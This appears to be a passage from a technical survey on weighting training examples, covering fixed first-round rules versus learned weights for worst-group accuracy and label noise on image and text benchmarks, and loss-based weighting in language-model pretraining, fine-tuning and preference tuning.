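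This is one re-implementation by researchers with a competing method, who give no error bars for it. MAPLE also weights the training of the whole network and uses the one-step rule, so either could explain its poor text results. Still, the re-implementation shows that learning a separate weight for every example is not enough to beat JTT.

GSR has the opposite pattern. It beats DFR only on the text datasets, by 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments. It ties with DFR on Waterbirds and is 1.3 points behind on CelebA.

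GSR's lead over DFR on MultiNLI may come more from its objective than from its individual example weights. DFR gives every group the same number of examples, while GSR concentrates on groups with high losses. Nguyen and colleagues compared these two approaches on the same frozen features, using 30% of the training data to refit the last layer. On MultiNLI, giving every group the same total weight reached 67.0%, while group DRO, which adjusts one weight per group, reached 78.0%. A large gain is therefore possible on this dataset without a separate weight for each example.

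### What each method needs in group labels

None of the methods in the next table needs group labels on the training set, but they use the validation set's group labels very differently.

| Method | Data that the weights apply to | Use of validation group labels |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | Whole training set | Choosing settings |
| AFR | 20% of the training set | Choosing settings |
| SELF | Half of the validation set | Choosing settings, on the other half |
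| DFR | Validation set | Choosing the penalty on one half, then balancing the whole set to refit the classifier |
| Last-layer group DRO | Half of the validation set | Fitting the classifier on that half and selecting it on the other |
| GSR | 10% of the training set | Learning weights on one half and selecting the classifier on the other |

The table leaves out MAPLE because its use of group labels is unclear. Qiao and colleagues list SELF as using no group labels, although LaBonte and colleagues used them to choose its settings.

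GSR and AFR are the closest pair for comparing learned weights with a fixed formula. Both train a network in the ordinary way, hold out part of the training set, and refit the last layer on weighted examples. GSR's average is 3.9 points higher, but GSR also uses half of the labelled validation set to learn the weights, whereas AFR uses labels only to choose its settings.

DFR and last-layer group DRO use the group labels without learning example weights. They beat AFR by 2.9 and 3.2 points, about three-quarters or more of GSR's lead over AFR, which leaves 0.7 to 1.0 points for learning the weights. The split is similar on CelebA, where Qiu and colleagues balanced AFR's weights using the true groups and recovered about four of the five points between AFR and GSR.

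The remaining lead is small enough that it could have other causes. The studies trained their networks separately and on different shares of the training data. GSR beats last-layer group DRO on three datasets and loses on CelebA. On CivilComments, Nguyen and colleagues trained with groups based on only one of the eight identities, which may have worsened their method's results.

Learned weights have a clearer advantage in some of the additional tests by Qiao and colleagues. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs, GSR reached 78.2% worst-group accuracy and DFR reached 71.4% with the same features, although GSR's standard deviation was 4.0 points. The researchers also trained networks on data without the minority groups and then refitted the last layer. In this test, GSR scored higher than DFR on MultiNLI (74.2% against 66.9%) but lower on Waterbirds (87.8% against 89.1%).

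Using labels directly can still work when they are scarce. Last-layer group DRO reached 87.8% with a twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set (about 60 images) and 87.3% with a twentieth of the CelebA set, while JTT scored 76.0% and 82.2% with the same amounts. Nguyen and colleagues retuned their method for these small samples, which may be why it did not fail as DFR did with five images.

### Overfitting to the target set

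On CelebA, GSR easily overfitted the target set when the same images were also used to select the classifier, even though those images never enter the training loss.

Qiao and colleagues explain this with the representer theorem, a standard result about regularised linear models. With GSR's penalty, the fitted classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. Changing the example weights changes this sum, which can fit the classifier to quirks of the target set. On CelebA, GSR adjusts 16,277 weights using only 9,934 target images, of which about 91 show blond men.

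Learning the weights therefore requires more labelled examples. After choosing its penalty, DFR refits the classifier on the whole validation set, while GSR can learn from only half of it. This gives DFR twice as many blond men to learn from on CelebA, which may explain its slightly better score there.

### Comparisons since 2025

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that last-layer retraining does not improve on ordinary training when the held-out set has the same group balance as the training set. If so, the benefit comes from better group balance, which AFR's formula and GSR's learned weights both provide without group labels on the retraining examples.

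LaBonte and colleagues had found otherwise when they held out 5% of the training set and refitted the last layer on it with balanced classes but unbalanced groups. Compared with class-balanced training on the whole set, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% to 77.9% on the four-group version of CivilComments and from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA, but fell from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI. They reported the best of four ways of splitting the data, which may exaggerate the gains but probably doesn't fully explain the 17.7-point rise on CivilComments.

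POTER, the 2026 method that calculates its weights only once, also does about as well as GSR when both can use group labels. It averages 84.1% over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and GSR averages 83.9%. The figures come from separate studies, but they provide no evidence that repeatedly adjusting the weights works better than calculating them once from the same kind of labels.

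## Mislabelled training examples

With clean training labels, learned weights do only slightly better than other methods that can use the same group labels. Wrong labels change the comparison, because rules that upweight a first model's mistakes also upweight mislabelled examples. In one set of experiments, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.6% to 2.7% when 30% of the training labels were wrong. Weights based on a target set can be much more robust to wrong training labels, but they depend on the labels in the target set.

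### Rare images and wrong labels with the same loss

Suppose a first model relies on the background and gives every bird on land a 10% probability of being a waterbird. A real waterbird on land then has a loss of 2.30 and a margin of −0.8. If a landbird on land is mislabelled as a waterbird, it has the same loss and margin.

The second training run should give the real waterbird more weight and ignore the mislabelled landbird. The two images also share a recorded label and a background, so a formula based only on these shared properties must give them the same weight. They differ only in the bird itself, which the first model made little use of.

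### Flipping a tenth of the Waterbirds labels

JTT's original error set on Waterbirds had about 258 images, 49 of them waterbirds on land. Suppose someone flips 10% of the training labels at random, and assume that the first model's predictions stay exactly as they were. Nine-tenths of the old errors remain errors. The other tenth drop out, because the wrong label now matches the wrong prediction. A tenth of the images that the model got right become new errors. The expected size of the error set is therefore

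0.9 × 258 + 0.1 × (4,795 − 258) ≈ 690.

| True group | In the error set, correct label | In the error set, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 44 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 62 | 12 |
| Waterbird on water | 122 | 92 |
| Landbird on land | 4 | 349 |
| Total | 232 | 454 |

Correctly labelled waterbirds on land fall from 19% of the error set to about 6%, and mislabelled examples now make up two-thirds of the set. With λ at 100, mislabelled examples are 10% of the training set but carry 62% of the total weight. Landbirds on land labelled "waterbird" have ten times the total weight of those labelled correctly, so the second model would learn to call the most common kind of image in the dataset a waterbird.

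The assumption about the predictions is a simplification, since a real first model would train on the flipped labels too. If it trained long enough to memorise some of them, those images would leave the error set, while any loss of accuracy from the noise would add more correctly labelled images. A smaller λ would reduce the harm from upweighting mislabelled images, but it would also upweight the rare images less.

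### Uniform noise

Jo and colleagues ran the experiment with real networks. They flipped each training label with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30% and kept a validation set with clean class and group labels. They tested group DRO, AFR, their own method, POTER, and KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours in feature space and then refits the last layer.

The figures for JTT and a method called END come from *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022). END uses a model's uncertainty to find examples that are probably free of the spurious feature and samples those more often in a second full training run. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent at each noise level.

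| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |
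| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

JTT and AFR, the two fixed rules based on a first model's errors, both do badly, though JTT's lowest scores may overstate the problem. JTT with λ = 1 is the same as ordinary training, which would probably score well above 2.7%, so better tuning might have avoided the worst of the drop. JTT's CelebA score at 20% noise is also very uncertain (±36 points).

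Group DRO has no first-round model, but wrong labels can still put examples in the wrong groups. If the recorded label defines the group, flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels leaves the group for waterbirds on land with about 50 real waterbirds and about 350 mislabelled landbirds. Group DRO then gives the most weight to a group in which 87% of the labels are wrong.

This doesn't happen on every noisy dataset. Group DRO reached 73.1% on coloured digits with 25% wrong labels. Perfect recognition of the digits would score about 75% if the test labels are equally noisy. The rare colour makes up a fifth of each class, so the groups are much closer in size than in Waterbirds. In the usual construction, the colours also follow the recorded label, so every group has the same share of wrong labels.

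POTER loses only 5.6 points on Waterbirds at 30% label noise, though it loses 12.2 on CelebA, where END does almost as well. POTER gives little weight to a landbird labelled "waterbird" because it looks unlike the clean reference waterbirds. The network that supplies the features for this comparison never trained on the noisy data.

The comparison favours POTER in one respect, because Jo and colleagues chose the reference set according to the kind of noise, which someone with a real dataset might not know. For uniform noise, they used equal numbers of common and rare images in each class. For clean data and for noise confined to rare groups, they used only the rare images.

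On CivilComments, 30% noise lowered AFR's accuracy only from 66.2% to 63.3%, while POTER's fell from 71.0% to 63.1%. Jo and colleagues explain that tuning on the validation set led to nearly equal weights for AFR, leaving little more than class balancing, which is enough for most of the gain on this dataset. A clean validation set can therefore limit the damage from noise by effectively disabling a fixed weighting rule, but this helps little on Waterbirds, where the rare groups need the extra weight.

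### Wrong labels only in the rare groups

Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only among waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and blond men. Flipping 60% of the labels in the two rare Waterbirds groups affects about 144 images, or 3% of the training set.

| Share of rare-group labels flipped | Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, KNN-RAD | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
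| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

KNN-RAD depends on most of an image's neighbours having the right label. When most of a rare group is mislabelled, a mislabelled image's neighbours tend to have the same wrong label.

Jo and colleagues did not report results for JTT or AFR in this test. A first-round loss would probably miss many of the wrong labels, because a waterbird on land labelled "landbird" fits the background and has a low loss. If JTT's first-round predictions again stayed the same, about 29 of the 34 mislabelled waterbirds on land would fall outside the error set. Only about 20 correctly labelled ones would remain in it, down from 49. These wrong labels would do harm mainly by keeping rare examples out of the error set, whereas uniform noise adds many common ones to it.

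### How clean the target set must be

The use of a small, clean target set goes back to Ren and colleagues. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, they flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, then repeated the test on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, learned weights reached 59.3% accuracy and ordinary training reached 37.8%. Ordinary training with early stopping, followed by fine-tuning on the clean images, reached 55.2%.

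The clean set could be very small. On CIFAR-10 with the same kind of noise, cutting it to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about 2%, and adding images beyond 100 brought no gain. Fine-tuning on the clean images needed about 1,000 of them to match reweighting. A network trained only on 100 clean CIFAR-10 images reached 15.9% accuracy, so the images were far more useful for choosing weights than as training data. Ren and colleagues tuned on a separate set of 5,000 images with labels as noisy as the training labels, so only the target set had to be clean.

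GSR learns weights for a held-out tenth of the training set. Qiao and colleagues tested it by flipping up to 40% of the class labels in that tenth, leaving the target and validation sets clean. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly. Almost all the mislabelled images from rare groups got weights near zero, while most correctly labelled rare images got more weight than common ones. Qiao and colleagues recommend spending a limited labelling budget on the target set.

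This was an easier test than the one Jo and colleagues ran. The network had learned its features from the other 90% of the training set, whose labels were untouched. The clean target set was also larger than the noisy set (600 images against 479), so a method such as DFR, which refits the last layer on validation images, would have avoided the noise. The experiment shows that learned weights can filter out wrong labels, but not that filtering works better than using the clean images directly. Jo and colleagues did not include GSR or MAPLE in their noise tests, so there is no direct comparison of learned weights and POTER when the whole training set is noisy.

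The labels in POTER's reference set do not have to be perfect. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of these class labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 87.9%, 85.7% and 82.5%, respectively. At 30%, about 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" showed landbirds, because the set has far more landbirds to mislabel. They apparently kept the original training labels, so the test doesn't show what happens when both sets have noisy labels.

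### Hard target sets that contain wrong labels

A target set chosen by first-round hardness is likely to contain many wrong labels. In the three-example toy case, C is the mislabelled landbird and has the lowest margin, so it would be the first to enter a hard target set. If the target set contains only C, the dot products that set the weights are −0.21 for A, 0 for B and +1.55 for C. Training images like C then get all the weight, and A and B get none. A training step of size one changes the shape parameter from +0.5 to −0.4, so a landbird's shape now shifts the model's prediction towards waterbird.

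Adding B to the target set helps only a little. The learned weights become 59% for C, 41% for B and 0% for A. Weighting in proportion to first-round loss gave 60% for C, 37% for B and 4% for A, so learning the weights against the hardest examples gives nearly the same result as this fixed rule.

Moving hard examples into the target set removes wrong labels from the training set. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the target set takes the hardest tenth of the data. If the first model is confident and right about most images, nearly all the wrong labels would end up in the target set, leaving the training set almost clean. If 40% of the labels were wrong, almost all the labels in the target set would still be wrong, but so would a third of those left in the training set, and the gradient rule would tend to favour these mislabelled training examples.

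This may be why Jain and colleagues found their hard target sets uncompetitive under very high label noise, though they give no figures for this. They do report gains on Clothing-1M, a set of about a million clothing photographs with labels that a program collected from the web. They report a 4.2% gain over ordinary training in their summary of results, and a relative gain of 1.3% for the simple hard target set. The end-to-end version, which picks the target set during training, beat the best competing method by about 0.85%. It also led by 1.53% on a version of CIFAR-10 in which 30% of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image.

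Jain and colleagues argue that such noise reflects how hard an image is more than careless labelling. For example, someone might label a coat as a jacket because the two look alike. Such an image still shows where the boundary between the classes lies, unlike one whose label was flipped at random.

### Trimming the highest losses

For randomly flipped labels, Jain and colleagues suggest borrowing a different remedy, ignoring the examples with the very highest losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, added this step to CVaR training after finding that CVaR was unstable on real data. On COMPAS, a dataset that records whether defendants reoffended, they repeatedly trained a model and deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049. CVaR then trained stably. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels harmed ordinary training slightly and CVaR badly.

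DORO avoids deleting examples permanently. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Sort the examples by their current loss.
2. Ignore the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Train on the worst fraction α of the rest.

In a batch of 1,000 with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, training drops the 10 hardest examples and uses the next 99. An example's weight therefore rises with its loss, then falls to zero for the hardest examples. In the toy case, this rule can discard C and choose B, but only because C has a higher loss than B.

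The table gives worst-group accuracy without added noise. The CelebA experiment used 16 overlapping groups, so its scores are not comparable with those for the usual four.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

Trimming helped CVaR on all three datasets, although the confidence intervals overlap on CivilComments. Zhai and colleagues chose the final models using group labels on the validation set. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory.

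DORO discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses, which harms rare groups because their examples also have high losses. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.005 and fell when ε grew much larger. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so an ε only slightly above the best value could discard as many images as that group contains. Waterbirds with 10% wrong labels would be much harder, because DORO's theory requires ε to be at least the noise rate. That means discarding about 480 images from a training set with only 56 waterbirds on land.

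The theory offers little protection in such cases. Let σ be an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss over the clean data, and let α be the smallest group's share. Zhai and colleagues proved that the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR loss and

(3σ / α) × √(ε / (1 − ε)).

But the definition of σ already limits that loss to σ/√α. The theorem improves on this only if ε is less than about a ninth of α. For Waterbirds, that allows about six wrong labels in the whole training set.

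Trimming by loss remains in use. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies it to models that predict the time until an event. It proves that the best solution to its trimming step keeps data in order of increasing loss until the kept data make up a share 1 − ε of the total weight. The step therefore removes rare examples with high losses first.

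Zhai and colleagues also proved that, in some cases, any method that has only the contaminated training data cannot avoid an error that grows with the noise rate. This limit does not apply to methods that also use a clean target set, because the set adds information from outside that data.

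## Hard-example weighting in language-model training

Giving more weight to hard (high-loss) examples has helped in some kinds of language-model training, and giving more weight to easy ones has helped in others. In pretraining, models improved when the easiest texts got less weight. In fine-tuning, they kept more of their earlier abilities when easy examples got more weight. In preference tuning, dropping the hardest examples gave large gains. Learned weights also work at language-model scale, but in the most direct comparison with a loss-based rule, the weights were learned per data source rather than per example.

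### One pass and a loss for every token

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Pretraining often makes a single pass over hundreds of billions of tokens. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a few passes over a much smaller dataset.

Two-round methods are awkward when training makes only one pass over the data. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* that a loss recorded on an earlier pass is useless if training never returns to the text, and that keeping a loss for every text in a web-sized corpus takes a lot of storage. A separate first-round model would have to score the whole corpus before the main run began. Sow and colleagues also dismiss weights learned against a small held-out set as ineffective for a general-purpose model,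 presumably because no small set covers all its uses.

The effect of the weights is unlikely to fade in a single pass over the training data, because the model never comes close to fitting every example.

The loss is also harder to interpret for text, because every token has its own loss, whereas each image in the earlier experiments has one label and one loss. Suppose a 100-token solution to a maths problem has one wrong digit with a loss of 5 and 99 ordinary tokens with a loss of 0.2 each. Its average loss is about 0.25. A correct solution in an unusual style, with a loss of 1 on every token, looks four times as hard by this measure.

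### Less weight on easy texts in pretraining

Sow and colleagues compute weights from the current losses in each batch. Their most successful rule, LinUpper, has three steps:

1. Rescale the losses to run from −1 to +1, and call the result h.
2. Give each text the score s = min(h + 1, 1).
3. Make its weight proportional to exp(s/r), where r starts large and shrinks during training.

With r = 1, the easiest text has 37% of the weight of a text in the middle of the difficulty range. All texts above the middle have the same weight, so the rule downweights easy texts without singling out the hardest ones. Of two other rules, one favoured the middle of the range and the other favoured both ends.

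In models with 120, 210 and 300 million parameters, only LinUpper did better than equal weighting. In the 300-million-parameter model, the average loss per token was 3.13 with equal weights, 3.10 with LinUpper, 3.19 when examples with mid-range losses got the most weight, and 3.21 when those with the highest and lowest losses did.

| Source of text | Loss with equal weights | Change with LinUpper |
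|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 4.27 | −0.07 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 4.22 | −0.07 |
| Books | 4.02 | −0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 2.88 | −0.03 |
| StackExchange | 2.49 | +0.01 |
| Scientific papers | 2.34 | 0.00 |
| GitHub (code) | 1.66 | +0.06 |

The sources with the highest losses improved most, and code, which has the lowest loss, got worse. LinUpper therefore seems to work partly by changing the mix of sources, much as JTT worked partly by balancing classes. Results on four reasoning tests fit this explanation. LinUpper raised average accuracy from 39.4% to 40.9%, but DoReMi, which weights whole sources, reached 41.0% on its own. Adding LinUpper to DoReMi raised accuracy by only 0.5 points more.

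The larger models trained only on web text, so a shift between code, books and web pages can't explain their results. Average accuracy over 19 tests rose from 46.56% to 47.55% for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 49.79% to 51.14% for the one with 7 billion. The smaller model improved on 11 of the 19 tests, which is weak evidence, and the larger on 14.

The cap on high losses seems to matter. Sow and colleagues proved that, for convex losses and a model that can fit every example, moving weight towards high-loss examples improves a bound on training error, as long as no example gets more than twice its equal share. Applying this result literally would mean doubling the weight of the hardest half and discarding the rest, which they say performs poorly in practice. *DataFlex* (2026) summarises their method as giving larger weights to higher-loss samples, without mentioning the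 cap on high losses.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, used nearly the opposite rule and report much larger gains. They weight whole domains, such as mathematics or general knowledge, in proportion to

1 / √(running average of the domain's loss).

In a simplified model, gradient noise grows with the square root of the loss, so a domain with four times the loss gets half the weight. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on seven parts knowledge text to one part mathematics, each mathematics token counted about 2.3 times as much as a knowledge token after warm-up. This implies that the loss on mathematics was roughly a fifth of the loss on knowledge text.

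| Weighting, 30 billion tokens | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 31.40% | 27.67% |
| Mathematics fixed at twice the weight | 32.27% | 38.59% |
| Adjusted by running loss | 32.24% | 39.80% |

The fixed weight did about as well as the adaptive one, but it took a series of separate runs to find. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens, with code added to the training data, the adaptive rule raised GSM8K accuracy by 17.06 points and the average score on five tests by 7.84 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gain of 17 points is unlikely to be noise.

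The two studies disagree less than their weighting rules suggest. Mathematics and code have low losses largely because much of the text is predictable, even when the model can't yet solve the problems. Models trained with LinUpper, which reduced the weight on code, got worse at predicting it, while Li and colleagues increased the weight on mathematics and their models got better at solving maths problems. When comparing sources, a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has nothing left to learn.

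### More weight on easy examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages what a model could do before. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, limit the damage with fixed weights from the pretrained model:

w = exp(−loss / median loss).

An example with no loss gets a weight of 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05. Like JTT, this scheme bases the weights on a first round of training, but here that round is pretraining, and harder examples get less weight instead of more.

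They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 395,000 maths problems. GSM8K measures the maths skill being trained, while MMLU and MBPP (short programming tasks) measure skills the models already had. The table also includes results for a method that penalises moving the parameters away from their original values.

| Model and training | GSM8K | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before fine-tuning | 24.49% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
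| Gemma, equal weights | 63.38% | 45.59% | 16.80% |
| Gemma, penalty | 62.85% | 48.43% | 24.80% |
| Gemma, easy examples upweighted | 62.55% | 49.31% | 26.80% |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 26.01% | 54.34% | 38.00% |
| Llama, equal weights | 66.95% | 45.29% | 17.80% |
| Llama, penalty | 66.87% | 51.28% | 33.60% |
| Llama, easy examples upweighted | 65.58% | 51.86% | 36.00% |

The weights preserved most of the old skills but lowered performance on the new one by about one point. The penalty did nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from staying close to the original model, however that is done. The weights reduced new-task performance more on image classifiers. A ResNet-50's average accuracy on six new tasks fell from 91.78% to 86.25%, although its accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning was 76.09% instead of 36.91%.

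Sanyal and colleagues also analysed a linear model, in which the weights slow training in one direction that leads away from the pretrained solution. Weighted and unweighted training still approach the same end point, so in this model the weights protect the pretrained solution only if fine-tuning stops early enough.

This is compatible with the case for upweighting hard examples on Waterbirds, because the aim here is to preserve what the first model can do, while the aim on Waterbirds is to change what the first model relies on.

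### Difficult pairs in preference tuning

Preference tuning teaches a model which of two responses people prefer. In the usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and the loss is

−ln sigmoid(β(a − b)).

Here a is the log of how many times more probable the preferred response has become since tuning began, b is the same for the rejected response, and β is a constant. A loss above 0.69 means that tuning has made the rejected response more probable relative to the preferred one.

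Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure difficulty by training on a random half of the data and computing this loss on the other half. They repeat this with three random splits, average the losses, and train the final model on only the easiest examples. The rest get a fixed weight of zero, as in SELF, and the first-round scores come from held-out examples, as in AFR.

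Including the difficult examples lowered win rates by 9.4% overall on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, in experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Presenting the easy examples in random order worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving the difficult ones out.

The next table compares ordinary DPO with training on the easiest half. The figures are win rates against responses from versions of GPT-4, and the length-controlled rates adjust for a judge's preference for longer answers.

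| Test | Mistral 7B, all data | Mistral 7B, easiest half | Llama 3 8B, all data | Llama 3 8B, easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

The AlpacaEval gains may be somewhat inflated. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO results from an earlier paper, and they chose the 50% cutoff after experiments on the same AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge. The gains on Arena-Hard, which they did not use to choose the cutoff, are smaller but still large.

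Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause of the harm. When Gao and colleagues reversed the preferences in the most difficult 40% of a smaller, cleaner dataset, performance still dropped, and they conclude that label noise is not the main cause. But the test only rules out that most of these labels were wrong, because if half were wrong, reversing all of them would still leave half wrong. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors.

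The researchers' explanation is that the difficult examples are beyond the model's capacity. In tests on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with its own difficulty ranking than with one from a 3-billion-parameter model. A fixed set of hard examples identified with a small first model may therefore be wrong for a larger one.

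### Group weights with a memory

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) updates group weights by a rule during training. It therefore falls outside the main comparison, which is between weights fixed after a first round of training and weights learned against a target set. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues tested the method on messages between patients and healthcare providers. The model had to assign each passage one of nine codes, such as "shared decision", and one of 38 sub-codes, and quote the supporting text. The training set had only 448 messages, and two of the nine codes accounted for more than 65% of the labels.

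Standard group DRO reacts to the losses in the current batch, where a rare code may have one example or none. *STaR-DRO* changes the procedure in three ways:

- It keeps a running average of each group's loss and compares it with the average for the groups in the batch.
- It can give a group exactly zero emphasis, so that the emphasis goes to groups that stay hard.
- It turns the emphasis into a multiplier that never falls below 1, so easier groups keep their ordinary weight before the final rescaling.

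With nine groups and a maximum multiplier of 10, a group with a third of the total emphasis would get a multiplier of about 4.2. The multiplier can apply to only the tokens of the relevant label and quotation, leaving the rest of the output at its normal weight.

On Llama 3.2 3B, standard group DRO lowered F1 (a combination of precision and recall) by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes relative to plain fine-tuning. *STaR-DRO* raised both by 1.13 points. The results varied with model size.

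| Llama model | Code F1: plain | Group DRO | *STaR-DRO* | Sub-code F1: plain | Group DRO | *STaR-DRO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 | 63.21 | 61.86 | 64.45 |
| 3B | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 | 64.90 | 63.55 | 66.03 |
| 8B | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 | 66.52 | 64.31 | 66.80 |
| 70B | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 | 67.78 | 68.68 | 69.30 |

Group DRO hurt the three smaller models but helped the largest. Size may not be the only reason for this difference, because Fodeh and colleagues trained the largest model with its original parameters compressed to four bits each. They write that *STaR-DRO* improved both scores at all four sizes, but code F1 fell very slightly for the 1B model.

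Removing the running average shrank the gains on the 3B model to 0.07 and 0.11 points, and removing the bounded multiplier left code F1 0.55 points below plain fine-tuning. So stability seems to matter as much as finding the hard groups, which fits JTT's poor results when Liu and colleagues recomputed its error set too often. However, gains of about one point are uncertain with such a small training set and no error bars.

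Standard group DRO lowered the average validation loss across groups on the 3B model from 0.328 to 0.301, but F1 fell. The loss covers every token of the output, including brackets and quoted text, so it can improve while the choice of code gets worse.

### Learned weights for sources and texts

*ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns how much to sample from each data source so that the trained model does well on a target set. Solving this two-level problem directly would require second derivatives, which take too much memory for large models. *ScaleBiO* instead trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted training data and one on the same data plus the target set. A source tends to gain weight if the copy also trained on the target set does better on that source than the other copy does.

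They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It chose 10,000 examples from 18 sources for conversation and 20,000 from ten sources for mathematics. The baselines include RHO-LOSS, which favours examples with a large gap between the model's loss and a reference model's, and LESS, which selects examples by their estimated influence. The table shows results averaged over the three models.

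| Method | MT-Bench (conversation, 0–10) | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per source | 6.03 | 58.3% | 25.2% |
| RHO-LOSS | 7.20 | 60.5% | 25.8% |
| LESS | 6.81 | 60.7% | 27.1% |
| *ScaleBiO* | 7.46 | 63.2% | 28.9% |

*ScaleBiO* beat RHO-LOSS on every model and test, but RHO-LOSS already provided most of the improvement on MT-Bench. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, *ScaleBiO* raised GSM8K accuracy to 87.1%, from 78.1% with equal weighting. RHO-LOSS and LESS ran out of memory at that size.

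Learning 18 weights is also much easier than learning one for each of millions of examples, and reduces the risk of overfitting the target set. Later work often keeps the number small. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) learns weights for two sources, and *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) learns one weight for preferred responses and one for rejected responses. Matching the target set's proportions does not always give the lowest test loss. In a bilingual test in *Select-then-differentiate*, *ScaleBiO* came closest to the target set's mix of languages, but another method had a lower test loss.

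Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization*, train a second network to weight the individual texts in each batch of eight. Their target set is LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in passages. A model with 370 million parameters trained this way on random data did better than models trained with equal weights on random or specially selected data. The weighting network also helped a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The evaluation covered nine other tasks, which is evidence that a small target set can guide general pretraining. But the weighting network was about as large as the smaller model, and the paper did not compare it with a loss-based rule such as LinUpper.

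*DataRater* (2025) uses models with 400 million parameters to learn how to score texts, and removes the texts with low scores. The best share to remove was the same for models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, whereas Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use more of the difficult data. One possible reason is that *DataRater* mostly detects poor text, which harms models of any size, while a high preference loss partly reflects what a particular model can't yet learn. *SEAL* (2024), which learns to select fine-tuning data that keeps a model safe, likewise reuses a selector from small models on larger ones to save computation.

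None of these studies compares fixed first-round weights with learned weights on the same language model and on out-of-distribution tests. *ScaleBiO* comes closest, but RHO-LOSS adjusts its weights during training, and the paper tests conversation and mathematics rather than performance on unfamiliar sources or neglected groups. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* argues that adjusting weights during training generalises better than selecting data beforehand, but it bases its weights on similarity between texts, not on a first model's errors.
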